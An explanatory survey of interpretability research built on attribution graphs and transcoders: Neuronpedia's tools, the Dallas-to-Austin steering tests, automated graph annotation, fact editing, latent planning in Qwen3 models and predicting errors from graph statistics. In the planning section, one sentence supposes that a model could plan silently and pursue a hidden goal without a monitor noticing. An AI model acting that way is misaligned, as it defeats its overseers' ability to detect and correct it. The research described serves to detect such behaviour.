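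In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues share, the "Texas" supernode consists of six features at the token "Dallas", between layers 4 and 20. Other supernodes stand for "capital", "state" and saying the name of a capital city. The graph's web address contains all of this information, so a user can share an annotated graph by copying the link.

On Neuronpedia, users can make the same kind of graph without writing code. They type a prompt and get a graph a few seconds later. Johnny Lin, who founded the site, wrote that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025. Users can also upload graphs made with other models or methods, and the site hosts Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

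On Neuronpedia, most features have a label written by a language model. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site improved these labels for attribution graphs. The older method mostly considered the tokens on which a feature was active, which works badly for features whose role is to predict the next token. One such feature was always active just before the number 8, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". The new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next and those the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8".

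Another of Lin's examples is a feature from the Dallas graph. Its old label was a mix of locations, political words and code, and its new label is "cities". The human annotator had put the feature in the supernode for capital cities, a more specific group than the new label. Lin expects the new method to be weaker on subtle patterns that span long texts, though he had not found a case of this. The labels are good for finding candidates quickly, but a user should read the example texts before basing an explanation on them.

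### Testing the Dallas graph

The steps so far describe the frozen model, so the last step is to intervene on the real one. The user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new activation, and the library returns the resulting next-token probabilities and the activations of the other features. These activations let the user test the middle of a graph as well as its end. For example, if the graph is right, reducing the Texas features should also reduce the features for saying "Austin".

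Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas case on Gemma 2 2B, and report using the CLT with 2.5 million features. They first made a second graph, for a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found California features in it. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt and multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4. They set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the Oakland prompt. They constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21, which prevents other features in those layers from reacting, so that the effects appear in later layers. These were the five most likely next tokens before and after:

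| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not in the top five |
| Fort | 0.036 | not in the top five |

The result is good evidence that Gemma represents the state as a separate step and that changing the state changes the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that step. A transcoder feature never has a negative activation, so multiplying its activation by −4 puts the model in a condition it would not reach by itself. Gemma may also have a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, like the one that appeared alongside the path through Texas in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This experiment doesn't show how much of Gemma's original 0.441 came from each kind of path.

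The paper has two inconsistencies. The text gives the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart of probabilities has "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph that the paper links to also uses Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders, not the CLT, as Hanna and colleagues' page on Neuronpedia shows. Neither inconsistency affects the main finding much, but the exact numbers may be hard to reproduce.

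In a second experiment, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of "baloncesto en la NBA".

Neuronpedia added interventions, which it calls steering, in August 2025. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, used them to suppress two steps of the Dallas graph one at a time. The model answered "Texas" when the "capital" supernode was suppressed, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when "Texas" was suppressed. These tests separate the two steps better than the California swap does, because each removed one piece of information and left the other. Lin considers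 this strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

### Neuronpedia in late 2026

At first, Neuronpedia could make graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. It added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, initially with prompts of at most 64 tokens and no steering. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced graphs for Gemma 3 in January. By June the site was running more than 20 models across its live tools, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), but it can make graphs only for models that have transcoders.

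In August 2026, Decode Research released a new engine it had built to run all of Neuronpedia's tools, including circuit tracing. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing* that the extra speed lets the site host larger models and accept longer prompts. In late November, Neuronpedia still featured Circuit Tracer on its front page, but since April the headlines on its blog have been about other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text.

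## What researchers outside the labs have done with the tools

Neuronpedia makes a graph in seconds, but a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate it fully. Several groups have tried to automate the annotation. Others have used the tools to find the features behind a particular fact, to study whether models plan ahead, and to predict when a model is making a mistake. Some of this work has ties to AI companies. Hanna did the planning study in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen of Anthropic as co-author, and one of the two studies on predicting mistakes comes from Meta.

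### Automatic annotation

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to annotate graphs they had made for Gemma 2 2B with circuit-tracer and the Gemma Scope transcoders. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five texts that activated it and the tokens it made more or less likely. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, merged duplicate groups and dropped irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents, and one of about 585 features cost about 60 cents.

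For comparison, the researchers used 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer's demonstration. They gave a language model the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked which feature belonged to the supernode. It chose correctly 93.4% of the time for GPT-5 mini's supernodes and 66.6% for the human ones. When it had to identify which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features, it scored 83.2% and 81.8%, respectively. The gap on feature descriptions probably overstates the pipeline's advantage, since GPT-5 mini had formed its groups from those same descriptions, while a person may group features by their role in the graph.

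The pipeline also found a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". Half the prompts were about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline missed such features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Setting the features in these supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had got wrong.

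It failed on arithmetic. Earlier work had shown that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Across about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt. The supernodes still scored 87% on a test in which the language model had to pick out a member feature, so a high score shows that a group is coherent but doesn't show that it explains anything.

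Patel, Zhang and Hu then searched for interesting graphs without knowing in advance what to look for. They annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate them for signs such as hidden intermediate steps. That left 10 for human review, of which two were interesting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage doesn't mention water, and when the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so the features may reflect a simple association between the two, and the researchers report no intervention to rule this out.

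Birardi and Paulo (2026) rely less on a language model's judgement in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, and fixed rules then name each feature according to where it is most active. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is", but on the other prompts it was active just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)". To test the names, they suppressed one state's features in Gemma 2 2B and amplified another's. Gemma switched to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, against 0.7% with random features. The figure is a best case, because a swap counted if any of seven combinations of supernodes (groups of features) worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable intervention strength. With Austin as the target, their supernodes worked for 40 of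 the 49 other states and human-made ones worked for 38. The method did less well on some other subjects, succeeding in 18.9% of swaps for the first names of painters.

### Finding the features behind a fact

Both of those methods interpret the features in a finished graph. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) instead change one fact in the model and look at which features change with it. They use MEMIT, an existing method that alters a fact by making small changes to the MLP weights, here in layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B. After one such edit, Gemma places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They make a graph of the same prompt before and after the edit, using the original 426,000-feature CLT both times, and compare the two graphs.

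A simple comparison isn't much use, because 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new. So the researchers also measured how much features moved on prompts about facts they had not edited, and kept only features that moved more than nearly all of those did. That left 14.0% of the edited graph as gained and 3.2% of the original graph as lost. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lost features included ones active on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and on the events of 1789. The gained features included ones for Caesar, for Romulus and Remus, and for rival popes.

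Friedman and Song tested whether these features mattered by intervening on the unedited model for 24 edits. They amplified the top 5% of gained features to promote the new answer, or suppressed the top 5% of lost features to remove the old one. As a baseline, they did the same with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer in the graph. The table shows the change in the answer's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, relative to the average over all tokens.

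| Intervention | Features chosen by comparing graphs | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Promote new answer, all changed features | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Promote new answer, filtered features | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress old answer, all changed features | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress old answer, filtered features | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing graphs helped find features for the new answer. For the old answer, the influence ranking did as well or better, and it needs only the ordinary graph of the unedited model. So there is little reason to edit a model just to find which features support the answer it already gives.

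The edit also made the graphs less complete. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. The CLT was trained to imitate the original MLPs, so whatever the edit added that the CLT can't reproduce ends up in the error nodes. The comparison can therefore show what the new fact activates but miss much of how the model now stores it.

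Further training did not fix this. The researchers trained the CLT on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text, but it met their stopping criterion after 100 steps, because one edited fact makes almost no difference on general text. Similarly, a base model's transcoders may work well on average when used on a chat or fine-tuned version, but still fail on the behaviour that training changed.

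### Whether models plan ahead

Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and it shaped the whole line, not just the last word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. Their interest is partly in safety, since a model that can plan without writing its plan down could pursue a hidden goal without a monitor noticing.

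Their definition is stricter than earlier ones, which often counted a model as planning if a later word could be predicted from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept, and this causes it to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to the planned word.

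Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A feature for Austin may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to output "Austin" two tokens later, which meets the forward condition. But the model would output "is" whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

In the main test, models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". All the models usually got "a" right, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a". Graphs for the 14B model showed features for "accountant" feeding into features that promote "an".

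When the researchers set such features to zero, the correct "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", "an" became much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. So these models seem to have part of the mechanism even though they often fail. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, which suggests that the "accountant" features act through other features and don't just promote "an" directly.

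For couplets, the evidence supports only forward planning. The researchers suppressed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model rhymed roughly 60% of the time without steering. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the new second line and from the original one, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the new line had not set up the rhyme any better than the original had. The 14B model planned short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

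This is one of the most informative uses of the public transcoders so far, because the definition set conditions that might not have been met, and for couplets half of them were not. It also shows why circuit work needs larger open models, since a negative result for Qwen3 14B is weak evidence about whether much more capable models plan.

### Predicting mistakes

Two studies feed statistics about graphs to a classifier instead of interpreting the features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and made a graph for each step of its written reasoning. The classifier predicted whether a step was wrong from statistics such as the number of active features, their average influence and how densely they were connected. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied much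 the same method to lines of code from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and used GPT-4o to judge which lines were wrong.

The usual measure here is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. Most of the baselines in the third column measure the model's confidence, and a few track how its activations change from layer to layer. The probes in the last column are small classifiers trained on the model's activations.

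| Task | Graph statistics | Best untrained baseline | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| Python | 79.9% | 51.4% | none |
| Java | 68.1% | 57.5% | none |
| C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% | none |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but the classifiers built on them are not yet practical detectors. To catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, the classifier would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones. The code results are also harder to interpret, because He and colleagues compared their trained classifier only with baselines that don't learn from labelled examples, and because they used Gemma Scope's base-model transcoders on the chat version of the model. Zhao and colleagues did include trained probes in their comparison, but those probes received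 only the average activation over a whole step.

Successful prediction also doesn't show that anyone understands the mistakes. The classifier has no information about what the features mean, and its statistics might partly reflect how long or difficult a step is. It mostly fails on new tasks, which suggests that it hasn't learned a general sign of faulty reasoning. Trained on arithmetic, the Meta classifier scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best baseline's 62.6%. A classifier trained on Java scored 55.4% on Python, down from 79.9%. That drop suggests that most of what the classifier learns is specific to a programming language, although He et al. call the signals universal because they beat one simple confidence measure. In the arithmetic test, removing the statistics about the graph's shape had the smallest effect, lowering the score from 92.5% to 90.9%.

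Both studies also corrected individual mistakes. When Llama multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Zhao et al. set a multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, and the model then reached the right answer. He et al. fixed a binary search in Gemma's code by suppressing a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching". These interventions show that the features affected the output, but not why they were active at the wrong time, and a few hand-picked successes can't show how often such a repair would work.

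### From one prompt to a general claim

Each attribution graph describes a single prompt. The fixed weights that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted for general claims only partly overcome this limitation, because the prompt still determines which features are active and where attention moves information. Rewording a question may therefore change the graph.

Researchers can learn more by making many graphs. The 97 successes on capitals are good evidence that Gemma usually represents the intermediate place, at least for prompts with that wording, but not that it always combines the place with "capital" in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen compared tasks as well as prompts, and concluded that Qwen3 has no single planning mechanism. It seems to have learned separate ones for different tasks, which they would not have discovered by studying only "a" and "an".

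Transcoders can also split a geometric structure into separate features. In Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, part of addition looks like a lookup table, with features for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. Researchers using other methods have found that language models can represent numbers along a helix, so that addition resembles a rotation. These findings may describe the same computation. If a model represented the twelve hours of a clock as points on a circle, a transcoder that has to keep few features active could learn a separate feature for each hour. Each feature would be accurate and easy to label, but the graph would not show that the hours form a circle or that adding three hours is always the same rotation. A graph with many separate cases is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them separately.

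### Whether neurons would do as well

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too soon, which calls into question whether transcoders are worth using. They tested how many units it takes to explain how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". If a circuit is good, setting everything outside it to average values should preserve the model's preference for the right verb, and setting the circuit itself to average values should remove that preference.

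Earlier comparisons had often treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons, but each entry mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching to a more accurate measure of influence, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts much as circuit-tracer does, closed the remaining gap to SAEs. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

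They also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the model. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed the same kinds of groups as Anthropic's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. On 50 similar questions, a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

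This is a strong case against assuming that neurons are useless, but a weaker one against transcoders, because the verb test compared neurons with SAEs and didn't include transcoders. The test also measured how few units a circuit needs rather than how easily a person can read them, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons to interpret easily.

Patel, Zhang and Hu provide a more direct comparison. They ran their annotation pipeline on Gemma 2 2B's neurons as well as its transcoder features, using the same 100 capitals prompts:

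| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Placed in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a supernode | 21.6% | 60.2% |

In one example, the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont and the neuron graph didn't. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the researchers had developed the pipeline on transcoder features. Still, the result suggests that transcoders make a graph considerably easier to read, at least on this task.

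Neurons have the advantage when the model changes, because they leave no error nodes even after an edit like Friedman and Song's. However, their old labels may no longer be accurate.
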